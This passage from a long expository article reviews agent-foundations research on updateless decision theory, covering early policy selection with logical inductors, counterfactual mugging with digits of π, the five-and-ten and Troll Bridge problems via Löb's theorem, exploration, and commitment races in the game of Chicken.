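2. Consider a list of programs, each of which takes the inductor's prices at time n and returns an act. Use the prices at time f(n) to estimate the expected utility of running each program, and choose the best.
3. Run the inductor until time n, and give its prices to the chosen program.
4. Perform the act that the program returns.

The agent still uses what it learns between the two times, and its policy determines how. One program on the list takes whichever act has the highest expected utility at time n, which is just act choice. The inductor at time 100 can rate this program highly even if it can't predict which act the program will return, much as a patient can plan to follow her doctor's advice before hearing it.

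The agent sometimes has to choose a policy at random, because otherwise it might never learn that a policy it rates poorly is good. This also deals with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent takes $5 instead of $10 because of a false belief about the option it never tries. The list of programs also has to grow slowly enough for traders to correct the inductor's estimates. When the list is long and many estimates are inaccurate, the program with the highest estimate is likely to be overrated. A trader can profit by betting against the top few programs, which corrects their prices.

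### A digit of π in place of the coin

In the mathematical version of the counterfactual mugging, the stakes are still $10 and $100, and Omega asks for money if some distant digit of π is odd. Let p be the agent's probability that the digit is odd. The policy of paying is then worth

(1 − p) × $100 − p × $10 = $100 − $110p

which is positive as long as p is below 10/11, or about 91%.

An agent that uses early policy selection will pay if computing the digit takes longer than f(n). At time f(n), a well-behaved market prices "the digit is odd" at about 50 cents, so paying has an expected value of about $45. The agent therefore adopts a program that pays, and it pays at time n even though it knows by then that the digit is odd.

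The choice of f matters a great deal. Suppose the digit is odd, the agent acts at time 10,000, and the inductor happens to start with a price of 97 cents:

| Time at which the agent chooses its policy | Price of "the digit is odd" | Value of paying | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 cents | −$6.70 | Refuse |
| 100 | 50 cents | $45 | Pay |
| 10,000 | $1 | −$10 | Refuse |

At time 1 the price is arbitrary, and a different inductor might have started at 3 cents. At time 10,000 the agent knows the fact it needed to disregard. If f grows more slowly, the agent will pay in more cases, including some where the digit is fairly easy to compute. But it will also choose its policies with cruder beliefs, and take longer to reach sensible ones. Demski regards this as a trade-off and offers no principled way to choose f. He calls the method a "dirty hack", but says it solves more problems at once than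 any other he knew of.

There may be no natural point at which an agent should stop computing and choose its policy. In the discussion of his later post *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski imagines a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many quick tests the agent should run before choosing. Suppose the number has about 100 digits. Omega asks for $1 if the number isn't prime, and pays $100 if it is prime and the agent would have paid otherwise. Paying is the better policy if the chance that the number is prime is above 1 in 101.

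About 1 in 230 numbers of this size is prime, so an agent that runs no tests should refuse. If it finds that the number is odd, the chance rises to 1 in 115, and it should still refuse. If it also finds that the number isn't divisible by 3, the chance rises to 1 in 77, and it should pay. If it tests further and finds that the number isn't prime, it should refuse again. The agent's policy depends on when it stops testing, and none of these stopping points is obviously right.

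One reader suggested letting the inductor's beliefs at an even earlier time, f(f(n)), determine how to use its beliefs at time f(n). The earliest stage would then have no better basis than before. The same reader warned that an agent could give control to beings that don't exist if it disregards too much, or miss chances to coordinate with beings that do exist if it disregards too little.

### A predictor that the agent can simulate

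In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent faces Newcomb's problem but has more computing power than the predictor. In Demski's version, both use logical inductors. Suppose the agent acts at time 10,000, and the predictor ran its inductor only until time 1,000 and filled the opaque box if it was at least 95% confident that the agent would take only that box.

By the time the agent acts, it can work out what the predictor concluded, and therefore whether the opaque box is full. If it chooses at that point, it takes both boxes, since that gets it $1,000 more either way. The predictor learns to expect this, so the agent finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000. It would have done better if it had been unable to work out the prediction.

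With early policy selection, the agent chooses its policy at time 100. It doesn't yet know the prediction, and the predictor has enough time to compute which policy the agent will choose, so adopting a one-boxing policy is strong evidence that the box is full. The agent therefore adopts one and gets $1,000,000. If it chose at time 2,000 instead, it might already know what was in the box, and it would go back to taking both boxes.

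The agent can average slightly more than $1,000,000 if it has a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee. By taking one box 96% of the time, it keeps the predictor's confidence above the 95% threshold and earns an extra $40 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, each additional percentage point of two-boxing brings in $10 and costs $10,000, so the agent always takes one box.

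This leads Demski to think that, of the three readings of "if my policy were this one", an agent has only evidential conditioning to work with. But he thinks this gives sensible results if the agent goes back to an early state of its own beliefs. An agent can view its problem from many levels of computing power, and the links between its policy and the outcomes look different from each. He thinks none of these views is uniquely correct, although some fit our intuitions about what would happen better than others.

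Sometimes the agent would even have to disregard its own existence. Suppose someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it a utility function under which planting is a nuisance. She examines its code and runs it only if she can tell that it will plant them. The agent would rather plant flowers than never exist, but once it knows that it exists, planting only lowers its utility. Early policy selection leads it to plant them if it has to choose a policy before it can infer that it exists. It can't choose that early if its starting axioms include facts about itself.

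Early policy selection fails in the Troll Bridge problem, which depends on an agent's proofs about its own reasoning. Early selection also commits the agent to the policy it chose at time f(n). That policy may be a clever program that checks whether other policies would do better, but nothing guarantees this. Demski would have preferred an agent that can keep thinking about which policy to use without regretting its earlier choices.

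### Gains in every branch and gains in some

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski separates two reasons for acting on an earlier state of belief. In what he calls all-upside cases, such as Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that makes the decision gets the benefit. Agents that choose their policies early get $1,000,000 and the others get $1,000, whatever their priors were. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the agent loses in some branches so that it can gain in others. The agent that hands over $10 gets nothing for it, and whether the policy is good depends on p.

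This distinction is useful for an agent whose early beliefs are unreliable. The agent can see that one-boxing is better in Agent Simulates Predictor without an accurate prior, because there is no trade-off between branches to weigh. Counterfactual mugging does involve a trade-off, so the agent needs a probability, and the inductor assigns different probabilities at different times. Demski suggests two mechanisms, one with a strong guarantee for all-upside cases and one with a weaker guarantee for the rest.

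One reader objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case. An agent that has worked out that the opaque box is empty will not get $1,000,000 by taking only that box. According to this reader, the cases differ because a one-boxing agent would never have faced an empty box, whereas the person whom Omega asks for $10 exists whatever she would do. A reply accepted this and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. All-upside commitments rule out possible worlds in a way that is certain to be an improvement, while ruling out worlds through mixed-upside commitments is a gamble.

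Another reader argued that an agent can't leave out the mixed-upside cases, because the followers of a theory that refuses to pay Omega will soon replace it. Demski answered that full updatelessness might be incompatible with uncertainty about logic. In that case, he wrote, we might have to give up the requirement that a theory never recommend its own replacement, and find another way to get what we wanted from that requirement.

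### Does the agent need to imagine false mathematics?

Suppose Omega says that it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, provided that you would have given it $1 otherwise. The second prime is 3, so it asks for the dollar. No reasonable prior gives much probability to the second prime being 4. But readers discussing Demski's post noticed that paying could still be a good policy if Omega chose the statement by a fair process. If it was equally likely to pick a true statement or a false one, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $1 = $49.50. If it searched for a false one, paying loses $1. Your uncertainty is then about how Omega chooses its statements, so you don't have to imagine that arithmetic is different.

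Another reader worked through the mathematical mugging with proofs in place of probabilities. The agent can find only short proofs, while Omega can find medium-length ones, which are enough to simulate the agent. Settling the coin takes a long proof. With Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000, the agent finds a short proof that if it pays, its payoffs in the two branches add up to $9,900. It finds no short proof of a higher total for refusing, so it pays.

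However, the agent hasn't shown that refusing is worse. Omega rewards the agent if Omega can prove "if the coin landed on the losing side, the agent pays". If there were a medium-length proof that the coin landed on the winning side, that conditional would be trivially true of every agent, and Omega would reward those that refuse too. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that the coin is hard to compute, which no short proof can do. A reply pointed out that a logical inductor doesn't need a proof. Experience, or the assumptions cryptographers rely on, can make it confident that coins of a certain type are hard to compute.

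*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post from May 2018, argues that there may be no coherent fact about what an agent would do if a digit of π were different. It considers a universal inductor as a possible source of the missing prior. This is a variant of the logical inductor that starts without any theorems and learns by ordinary conditioning. Going back to its prior doesn't make it ignorant of the digit, because the digits of π follow a simple rule, and a powerful universal inductor that has seen enough of them will predict the later ones correctly.

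Suppose such an agent is 99% sure of the digit's true value. Omega asks for $1 if the digit is 0, and pays $2 if the digit is 1 and the agent would have paid had it been 0. If the digit is 1, the agent expects a policy of paying to earn 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $1 = $1.97, so it adopts the policy. If the digit is 0, the agent expects the policy to lose $0.97, so it refuses. The agent is therefore willing to pay only when the digit is 1, in which case Omega doesn't ask for money.

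Whether this works depends on what Omega simulates. To find out what the agent would do if a digit of π were 0 instead of 1, Omega has to alter some of the agent's calculations. But an inductor's traders may compute π by thousands of methods, some of them hard to recognize. If an inductor's main traders use a method that Omega fails to detect, the simulated inductor still believes that the digit is 1, so it is willing to pay and gets the reward. If another inductor's traders use a familiar method, its simulated version believes that the digit is 0, so it refuses and gets nothing. The two agents hold the same beliefs in reality and differ only in how they calculate. The post concludes that the problem is unfair in the sense that matters for tiling, because the reward depends on how an agent thinks instead of what it does.

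The post also argues that an agent should often learn more before it chooses a policy. Suppose the stakes are the same but Omega uses a random bit, and the agent may first look at a clue that matches the bit 75% of the time. If it always pays, it averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks, it can restrict itself to paying when the clue is 1:

Clue is 1: 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25

Clue is 0: refuse, $0

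Each clue is equally likely, so this averages $0.625, and looking is better. The result depends on Omega keeping the clue fixed when it considers what the agent would have done on the other bit. If Omega changes the clue along with the bit, the agent does best to choose its policy before looking. The post's general rule is that the agent should first update on everything that will stay the same in the predictor's simulation, then choose a policy for the rest. On this view, the agent is trying to influence the computation that the predictor actually runs, and doesn't need to care about worlds with different mathematics.

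### Mugging with evidence

In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues make a similar point with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration, then once more for the usual stakes, asking for $10 on heads and offering $100 on tails. The best policy depends on what Omega considers when the coin lands tails.

Suppose Omega considers only what the agent would do on heads *after the same demonstration*. Each demonstration then leads to a separate mugging, so the agent should use what it has seen to estimate the chance of heads. It should pay if that chance is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. If all biases were equally likely beforehand, nine heads in nine tosses put the chance at exactly 10/11, which leaves the agent indifferent, and a tenth head would make it refuse.

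Suppose instead that Omega averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total chance that the agent would pay. Refusing after a run of heads now also lowers the chance of getting the $100 after every other demonstration. If a demonstration has probability q, being willing to pay after it adds 0.5 × $100 × q to the expected reward and costs at most $10 × q. So the agent should pay no matter which demonstration it has seen.

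An agent that follows UDT 1.1 therefore acts as if it had updated on the demonstration exactly when Omega's reasoning takes the demonstration as given. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its computations in the same way. It could then rely on its later, better beliefs in most situations, and a terrible early prior would do little damage. They admit it isn't yet clear how to achieve this, partly because nobody has a good definition of an "observation" that comes from thinking.

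### Bayesian Logical Induction

They suggest treating the agent's whole state of belief as its observation, so that a policy assigns an act to every possible list of prices. To evaluate such a policy in advance, the agent needs probabilities for its own future price lists. But at any time an inductor has seriously priced only a limited number of sentences, and a sentence that states all of those prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. The market therefore has no meaningful price for the sentences the agent needs.

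Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, proposed a remedy called Bayesian Logical Induction. He calls the sentences that the market really trades small and all the others large. Changing the prices of large sentences doesn't let any efficient trader exploit the market, so one is free to choose them. He chooses them so that, if the agent conditions today on tomorrow's price list being Q, each of its probabilities becomes the one in Q. Today's price for a statement φ must then be the average of its possible prices tomorrow:

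P today(φ) = Σ P today(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q(φ)

The sum runs over the possible lists, and rounding the prices keeps the number of lists finite. If a statement costs 50 cents today, for example, the agent might expect it to cost 80 cents or 20 cents tomorrow, with equal probability. Tomorrow the agent learns which list is the real one and changes its mind by an ordinary Bayesian update. An earlier state of the inductor can then serve as a prior over its later states.

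The equation alone isn't enough to make these beliefs sensible. An agent that is certain its prices will never change also satisfies it, since today's price is then the average of tomorrow's. Any later change of mind would be an update on something it had given probability zero. Its small beliefs would also conflict with its large ones, because a logical inductor learns that its prices do change. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete.

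UDT also needs the agent to predict what would happen if it responded to a certain price list with a certain act. These predictions also involve enormous sentences, so the agent has to extend what it knows about the consequences of its behaviour from sentences it can handle to ones it can't. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further requirements would help. The first is that the expected value of A + B equals the expected value of A plus that of B. The second, which Martín Soto proposed, is that an agent that believes something holds in every case should believe it of each particular case, however long the sentence describing that case.

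They conjecture, but haven't proved, that some version of these requirements would let an agent with limited computing power follow UDT 1.0 and have no incentive to replace it. In 2023 Soto and Demski specified a version of UDT for a logical inductor with some added conditions, but Demski and colleagues describe it as not very good, and it didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

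## Reasoning about one's own decision procedure

To compare policies, an agent has to consider what would happen under policies it won't adopt. If the agent is a deterministic program, its code already determines which policy it will adopt. Supposing that it adopts a different one means supposing that a fixed calculation has a different result, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7000.

### What follows from a contradiction

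In elementary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, which is called the principle of explosion. Suppose that a program returns 5 and also that it returns 10. Then 5 = 10. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0 = 5, and multiplying by 200,000 gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an option that pays nothing also pays a million.

Barnett uses the principle that anything follows from a contradiction to object to functional decision theory (FDT), which values an act by what would follow if the agent's decision function returned it. Say that act a pays 10, act b pays 5, and the function returns a. To evaluate b, the agent supposes that the function returns b. This contradicts the fact that it returns a, so the agent can derive that b pays 100, and FDT then recommends b. The same method could justify any act. Barnett says that Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical problem rather than a philosophical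 one, since people manage to reason about mathematical claims they are unsure of. He is willing to grant this, because there is no agreed analysis of causation either, but he suspects that a theory that runs into such contradictions is based on the wrong question.

Conditional probability doesn't avoid the difficulty. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent certain it won't perform the act has to divide zero by zero to calculate this.

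Some impossible suppositions seem to have sensible consequences. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for solving a large class of problems, including those that protect encrypted messages. If there were such a method, much of the internet's security would fail. Soares and Fallenstein note in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that this claim would still seem right after someone had proved that no such method exists. A theory of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if some false mathematical statement were true, would have to explain why this one is right, even though logic lets us derive any conclusion from a statement that has been disproved.

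### The five-and-ten problem

The difficulty arises even in a very easy choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, it knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which simply pay it whatever it takes. It proceeds as follows:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
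2. If the search turns up a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none and take the $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs. An example of such a theory is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe proofs and programs because one can encode them as numbers. Let □P mean "the theory proves P". Löb's theorem is then

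□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if the theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. The theory can therefore prove in advance that a proof of a sentence would guarantee its truth only if it proves that sentence anyway.

Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent then finds the proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
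3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well. This is the material conditional from the happy dance problem, which counts as true whenever its "if" part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent's own theory can prove step 5, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical mistake, and P is true. The agent's error is to treat a conditional as information about what the $10 is worth, when the conditional is true only because the agent won't take the $10. Searching for longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

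The procedure treats the two bills differently, which Demski and Garrabrant admit is slightly unfair. An agent that looked for any proofs about what the bills pay, shortest first, would quickly find the correct ones and take the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too. If someone replaces the agent's surroundings with a more complicated program that does the same thing, the correct proofs get longer while the spurious ones stay about the same length, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

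Making the agent a little unsure of its own behaviour often doesn't help either. Suppose it always takes the left path, worth 5, although the right path is worth 10. It knows that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, so the probability of going right isn't zero. But a damaged agent would also make other mistakes, which would lower the payoff by 20 on average. The agent therefore estimates that going right is worth −10, and keeps going left.

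### A better way to search for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a form of updateless decision theory that avoids the spurious proof. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through its acts and looks for a proof that the act leads to that outcome. It takes the first act for which it finds a proof.

With the two bills, the agent starts with the outcome of getting $10. There is a simple proof that taking the $10 leads to it. Suppose there were also a spurious proof that taking the $5 leads to it, and the agent checked the $5 first. It would take the $5 and get only $5, so arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic proves only truths, this can't happen, and the agent takes the $10. More generally, the agent gets the best outcome that it can prove to be available.

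In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent first looks for a proof that either act leads to the best payoff, 3, and finds none. It then tries a payoff of 2, proves that cooperating leads to it because its twin runs the same code, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, whereas a graph with a node for its algorithm would require someone to recognise the same algorithm even in a twin written in another programming language. The graph would also require a rule for how changing one algorithm affects others that resemble it.

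This method defines good choice but isn't a practical program, because no computer can determine in general whether a proof exists. It also can't handle outcomes that depend on chance, and it may recommend the wrong output for other programs. Suppose a program always returns "low", and the payoffs for "high", "medium" and "low" are 3, 2 and 1. If the method checks "medium" before "high", it will recommend "medium", because the program provably never returns "medium" and so "if it returns medium, the payoff is 3" is trivially true. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that logical implication may be the wrong way to represent what would follow from an act.

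### Exploration as a repair

Agents that use probabilities can face a version of the five-and-ten problem too. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a logical inductor (a kind of market in mathematical statements, invented by Garrabrant and colleagues) in which one trader starts with most of the money. The trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10, and the market cancels these bets whenever the agent takes the $5. Since the agent relies on the market's prices, it always takes the $5, so the trader can repeat the bet forever without losing money.

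The usual repair is exploration: the agent occasionally tries each act, whatever result it expects. Once the agent takes the $10, the trader has to pay. For agents that rely on proofs, the corresponding repair is the "chicken rule": if an agent proves it won't perform an act, it immediately performs that act. If its theory is consistent, such an agent can never prove in advance which act it will reject.

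The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest preventing this by having the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do.

An agent that explores on 1% of its decisions makes about 10 arbitrary choices in every 1,000, any of which could be disastrous. It also learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the applicant steals only on a rare, unforeseeable impulse, she gets both the job and the goods, so her experience suggests that stealing is worthwhile. But if she made a habit of it, the interviewer would recognize this in her and reject her. The learners that Bell, Linsefors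 and colleagues studied go wrong for the same reason when they settle on two-boxing.

The 2017 post *Predictable Exploration* proposes that the agent explore whole policies early in its thinking. The agent can't foresee its exploration at that stage, but a predictor that thinks for longer can, and will react to the policy as it would if the agent followed it regularly. Early policy selection, in which an early state of a logical inductor chooses how to use later states, includes this kind of exploration.

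### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge, a problem that is mainly the work of Sam Eisenstat, turns exploration against the agent. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up exactly when the agent crosses because it is exploring. In *Musings on Exploration* (2018), staying put is worth 0.5, crossing safely is worth 1, and crossing when the bridge blows up is worth 0. Suppose the agent explores on 1% of rounds, and always by crossing. On the other 99%, it can either cross or stay:

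Cross: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Stay: 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.495

An agent that expects an explosion from the start will never find out that it is wrong. It crosses only when it explores, and every time it does, the bridge blows up. The more surprising claim is that even an agent that starts by crossing happily will eventually stop. Let B be the sentence "if I cross, the bridge blows up". The argument is about a single round:

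1. Suppose the agent has found a proof of B.
2. Suppose also that it crosses. It must be doing so either because it expects more from crossing than from staying, or because it is exploring.
3. Having proved B, it expects 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying, so it isn't crossing because it expects more.
4. It must therefore be exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.
5. So if B is provable, then crossing does lead to an explosion, which is what B states.
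6. The agent can prove step 5 for itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove B.
7. Once it has found this proof, it refuses to cross except when it explores.

From then on, its experience agrees with B, because all its crossings are exploratory and the bridge blows up every time.

Step 3 requires only that an explosion be worse than staying, so the agent isn't weighing a risk. If an explosion were worth 0.49 instead of 0, the agent would still refuse to cross, giving up a safe crossing worth 1 to avoid losing 0.01.

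The agent treats crossing as evidence about why it is crossing, much as an evidential agent treats smoking as evidence of a lesion. A chess player who thought this way might see a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but expect to lose if she tried it. She would reason that only bad players give up their queens, and that bad players bungle the moves that follow. She would be treating the move as evidence about her skill and ignoring the fact that it forces checkmate.

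In an older version for agents that act only on proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. Refusing to cross is easier to defend there, because such an agent can't prove its own theory consistent, so it can't prove that crossing is safe. Its reasoning is still odd, because it concludes that the bridge *would* blow up, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need proof that crossing is safe, so its refusal looks like a plain mistake.

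### Why choosing early doesn't help

Under early policy selection, an agent that acts at time n chooses its policy at time f(n). If it hasn't found the proof of B by then, it can still adopt a policy of crossing. But f(n) grows with each round, so eventually the agent finds the proof before it chooses. If finding the proof takes until time 1,000 and f is the square root, the agent may cross on rounds before time 1,000,000, but it refuses after that.

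In Troll Bridge, making f grow more slowly only postpones the agent's refusal to cross. The same argument against crossing works in every later round, so once the agent can find it early enough, it never goes back to crossing. By contrast, a slow f can help indefinitely in the counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, because Omega can use a harder digit each time and the agent still won't know the digit when it chooses.

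This result is less certain than the one about five-and-ten. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski gives only a proof sketch, which he hadn't checked in detail, and says he is "fairly sure" of the conclusion. The sketch requires the market's prices to be consistent with a proof once the market has found it. A logical inductor guarantees this only in the long run, so the agent must also be able to tell that it has run long enough. The sketch also needs a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches, because the standard theorem covers proofs of any length and a real agent can search only for a limited time. One reader doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money insisted on crossing.

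*Passing Troll Bridge*, also from 2018, looked at variants of logical induction. A variant whose prices jump to 100% as soon as it proves something will "probably" refuse to cross. The standard version has a loophole that appears to allow the same failure and might also let spurious proofs back in. An agent whose prices follow its proofs more loosely can avoid this failure, because it may cross even after proving B, which breaks step 3. Demski finds this unsatisfying because following proofs more closely seems to improve the agent's beliefs, yet here it would make the agent's decisions worse.

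### Changing the output or changing the program

To consider an act that an agent won't take, Soares and Fallenstein keep the agent's program fixed and suppose that the program returns a different output. They want a formal account of which laws of logic this supposition breaks and what it leaves intact, but they concede that there may be no satisfactory general account.

Barnett keeps logical truths fixed and supposes that the agent has a different decision function. He draws on a distinction philosophers make between two readings of sentences such as "the winning number could have been 12". If 7 won the lottery, the sentence is sensible when it means that 12 could have won, but absurd when it means that the number 7 could have been 12. Similarly, the agent's decision function couldn't have returned a different act, but the agent could have had a different function. She can suppose this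 without contradiction, even though it is false. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she holds fixed that her twin has the same function as she does, whichever function that is.

A related proposal makes the agent's source code depend on its policy. Suppose a robot reads its code, A, and goes left. Under this proposal, if it had gone right, it would have had different code, B, and read that instead. The programmers would have had to write B, so supposing that the robot went right also means supposing a different past. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem no longer works, because a proof that code A takes the $5 does not apply to a robot with different code.

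The hard part is deciding which different code to imagine. Suppose the robot has learned over 1,000 rounds that left pays $10 and right pays $5. A program that would still go right would be strange, and the world that produced it might be strange in other ways too, so perhaps right pays $100 there. A critic of the proposal worried that the robot would go right for this reason. The reply was that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximises its winnings and picks the smaller sum.

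Another view, called counterfactual nonrealism by its supporters, denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, an agent that hasn't finished deciding doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary conditionals about each of its acts. Once it knows its choice, the conditionals about the other acts become trivially true and no longer useful. A drawback is that an observer with more computing power, who knew the choice all along, can't use the same conditionals to judge whether it was a good one. Spurious proofs also return if the agent becomes sure of its choice too early.

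Nonrealism is close to Demski's 2017 view that conditioning from an early state of belief is good enough, although no such state is uniquely correct. He thought we feel there must be a correct answer because we look at decision problems from outside, where we can try one agent after another and see how each does. An agent inside the problem can't do this. Demski and Garrabrant accept the point but don't think it settles the matter, since intelligent agents do somehow make decisions and we still can't explain how.

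Troll Bridge is a difficult case for Demski's view, because conditioning eventually gives the wrong answer there from every early state. A causal decision theorist would hold its chance of exploring fixed at 1%, value crossing at 0.99, and cross. But in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should not differ. If what an agent expects *were* it to cross differs from what it expects *given* that it crosses, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and that together are certain to lose it money. He concludes that evidential decision theory gives the correct counterfactuals, while calling Troll Bridge "real and concerning". *Musings on Exploration* treats the problem as less concerning, because a similar trap could plausibly catch almost any agent, whatever its decision theory.

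### Which decisions need a model of the decider

Most decisions don't require an agent to reason about its own procedure. The clinic that chooses whom to treat can compare the effects of treating and not treating without asking what its own rules would lead it to do. People also have no trouble choosing $10 over $5. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would take the $5 only if she were blind, but she still knows that $5 is worth less. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to fail at such choices either. They study the problem because it shows how little we understand what "would happen" means, even when the agent knows everything about its surroundings.

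An agent that learns only from results can also do without a model of its own reasoning. In Troll Bridge, such a learner's behavior depends on its first estimate of the value of crossing. If the estimate is high enough, it crosses almost every time and averages a payoff close to 1. It never looks for a proof that it should stop, so an argument can't lead it to abandon a policy that works. If the estimate is low, it crosses only when exploring, and this never changes.

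An agent does need a self-model when something else in the world examines or runs its decision procedure and the agent can't learn by trial how its policy affects the result. Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma are examples if the agent faces them only once. An agent also needs a self-model to decide whether to trust a later version of itself. Here too, Löb's theorem limits what the agent can prove. An agent that acts only on proofs would want to prove that if its successor proves an act safe, the act is safe. If the successor uses the same theory, this statement has the form □P → P, so the agent can prove it only for acts it can already prove safe itself.

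In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues report that this obstacle held back early work on tiling agents, which have no incentive to replace themselves. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can rely on a successor without first proving that all the successor's conclusions are true. Armstrong didn't prove that these agents tile, which the 2025 paper does under its assumptions. But if the Troll Bridge argument is sound, reasoning with probabilities doesn't protect an agent from every argument based on Löb's theorem.

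## Other agents that also choose policies

Omega uses a fixed rule to decide whether to pay, based on its prediction of what the agent would do. Another agent may instead be choosing its own policy while trying to work out what the first agent will choose.

### Chicken

Two drivers speed toward each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or go straight. Each would like the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. The payoffs to one of them are:

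| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3 | 1 |
| Go straight | 4 | 0 |

In this game, called Chicken, each driver does best to swerve if the other goes straight and to go straight if the other swerves. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player could improve on by changing only her own. Chicken has two in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't. In a third, each driver privately tosses a fair coin to decide whether to swerve. Both acts then have an expected payoff of 2, and the drivers crash a quarter of the time. If they instead used a single coin toss that both could see to choose who swerves, each would average 2.5.

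Suppose Ann commits to going straight, and Ben learns this before he acts. He gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so he swerves, and Ann gets 4. If Ben can predict her policy, she doesn't have to throw out her steering wheel. She only needs a policy of going straight whatever he does. The fixed-chances condition fails here, because what she sees Ben do depends on her policy. But if Ben has the same policy, they crash and both get 0.

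Whether Ann should commit therefore depends on whom she expects to meet. Let s be the probability that the other driver responds to her policy, and 1 − s the probability that he has committed to going straight. Suppose that two drivers who haven't committed average 2, as they do with private coins. Then:

Commit: s × 4 + (1 − s) × 0 = 4s

Respond: s × 2 + (1 − s) × 1 = 1 + s

Committing is better when s is above 1/3. If Ann and Ben each think s is 1/2, they value committing at 2 and responding at 1.5, so both commit and they crash. Their arithmetic is correct, but each has a wrong prior about the other.

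### Demski's argument

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski argues that updateless decision theory (UDT) has no good way to avoid such outcomes. His argument has four premises:

1. *Choosing a policy amounts to moving first.* An agent that uses policy choice would like others to take its policy as given and respond to it. It loses nothing by deciding early, because "wait and see" is one of the policies it can choose.
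2. *Two agents can't both move first.* If Ann and Ben both choose policies, each has to choose without having seen the other's choice. Demski compares this to writing decisions on slips of paper with no peeking.
3. *Each therefore decides on less and less information.* Ann has a reason to settle her policy before she works out anything about Ben, so that he has to adapt to her. Ben has the same reason. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".
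4. *Choosing among equilibria seems to need learning.* In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game many times, in reality or in imagination, and adjust to each other. An agent that sets aside what it learns can't do this.

In this argument, Ann moves "first" if Ben takes her policy into account and she doesn't take his into account, regardless of when each of them chooses. The race also makes the problem harder, because each agent has less time to choose among policies, which far outnumber acts.

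A UDT agent can coordinate with its later selves and its copies because they all have the same prior. Two separate agents may have different priors. People often have similar expectations because they have learned much the same things from living in the same world, but agents that go back to their beliefs from before they learned anything lose this source of similarity. Demski thinks the same problem affects moral theories in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be.

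The fourth premise is the least secure, and Demski says he is conveying intuitions rather than proving anything. Learning doesn't guarantee a good result either. When players meet repeatedly, very many outcomes can be equilibria, including bad ones (a result known as the folk theorem). In repeated Chicken, for example, one driver can go straight every day while the other swerves, and neither gains by changing.

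Demski still thinks an agent should be updateless about ordinary observations. He doubts this makes sense for the results of the agent's own thinking, but is uncomfortable treating the two so differently. He suggests that an agent might learn when to be updateless instead of relying on a fixed prior from the start.

### Is there a best player?

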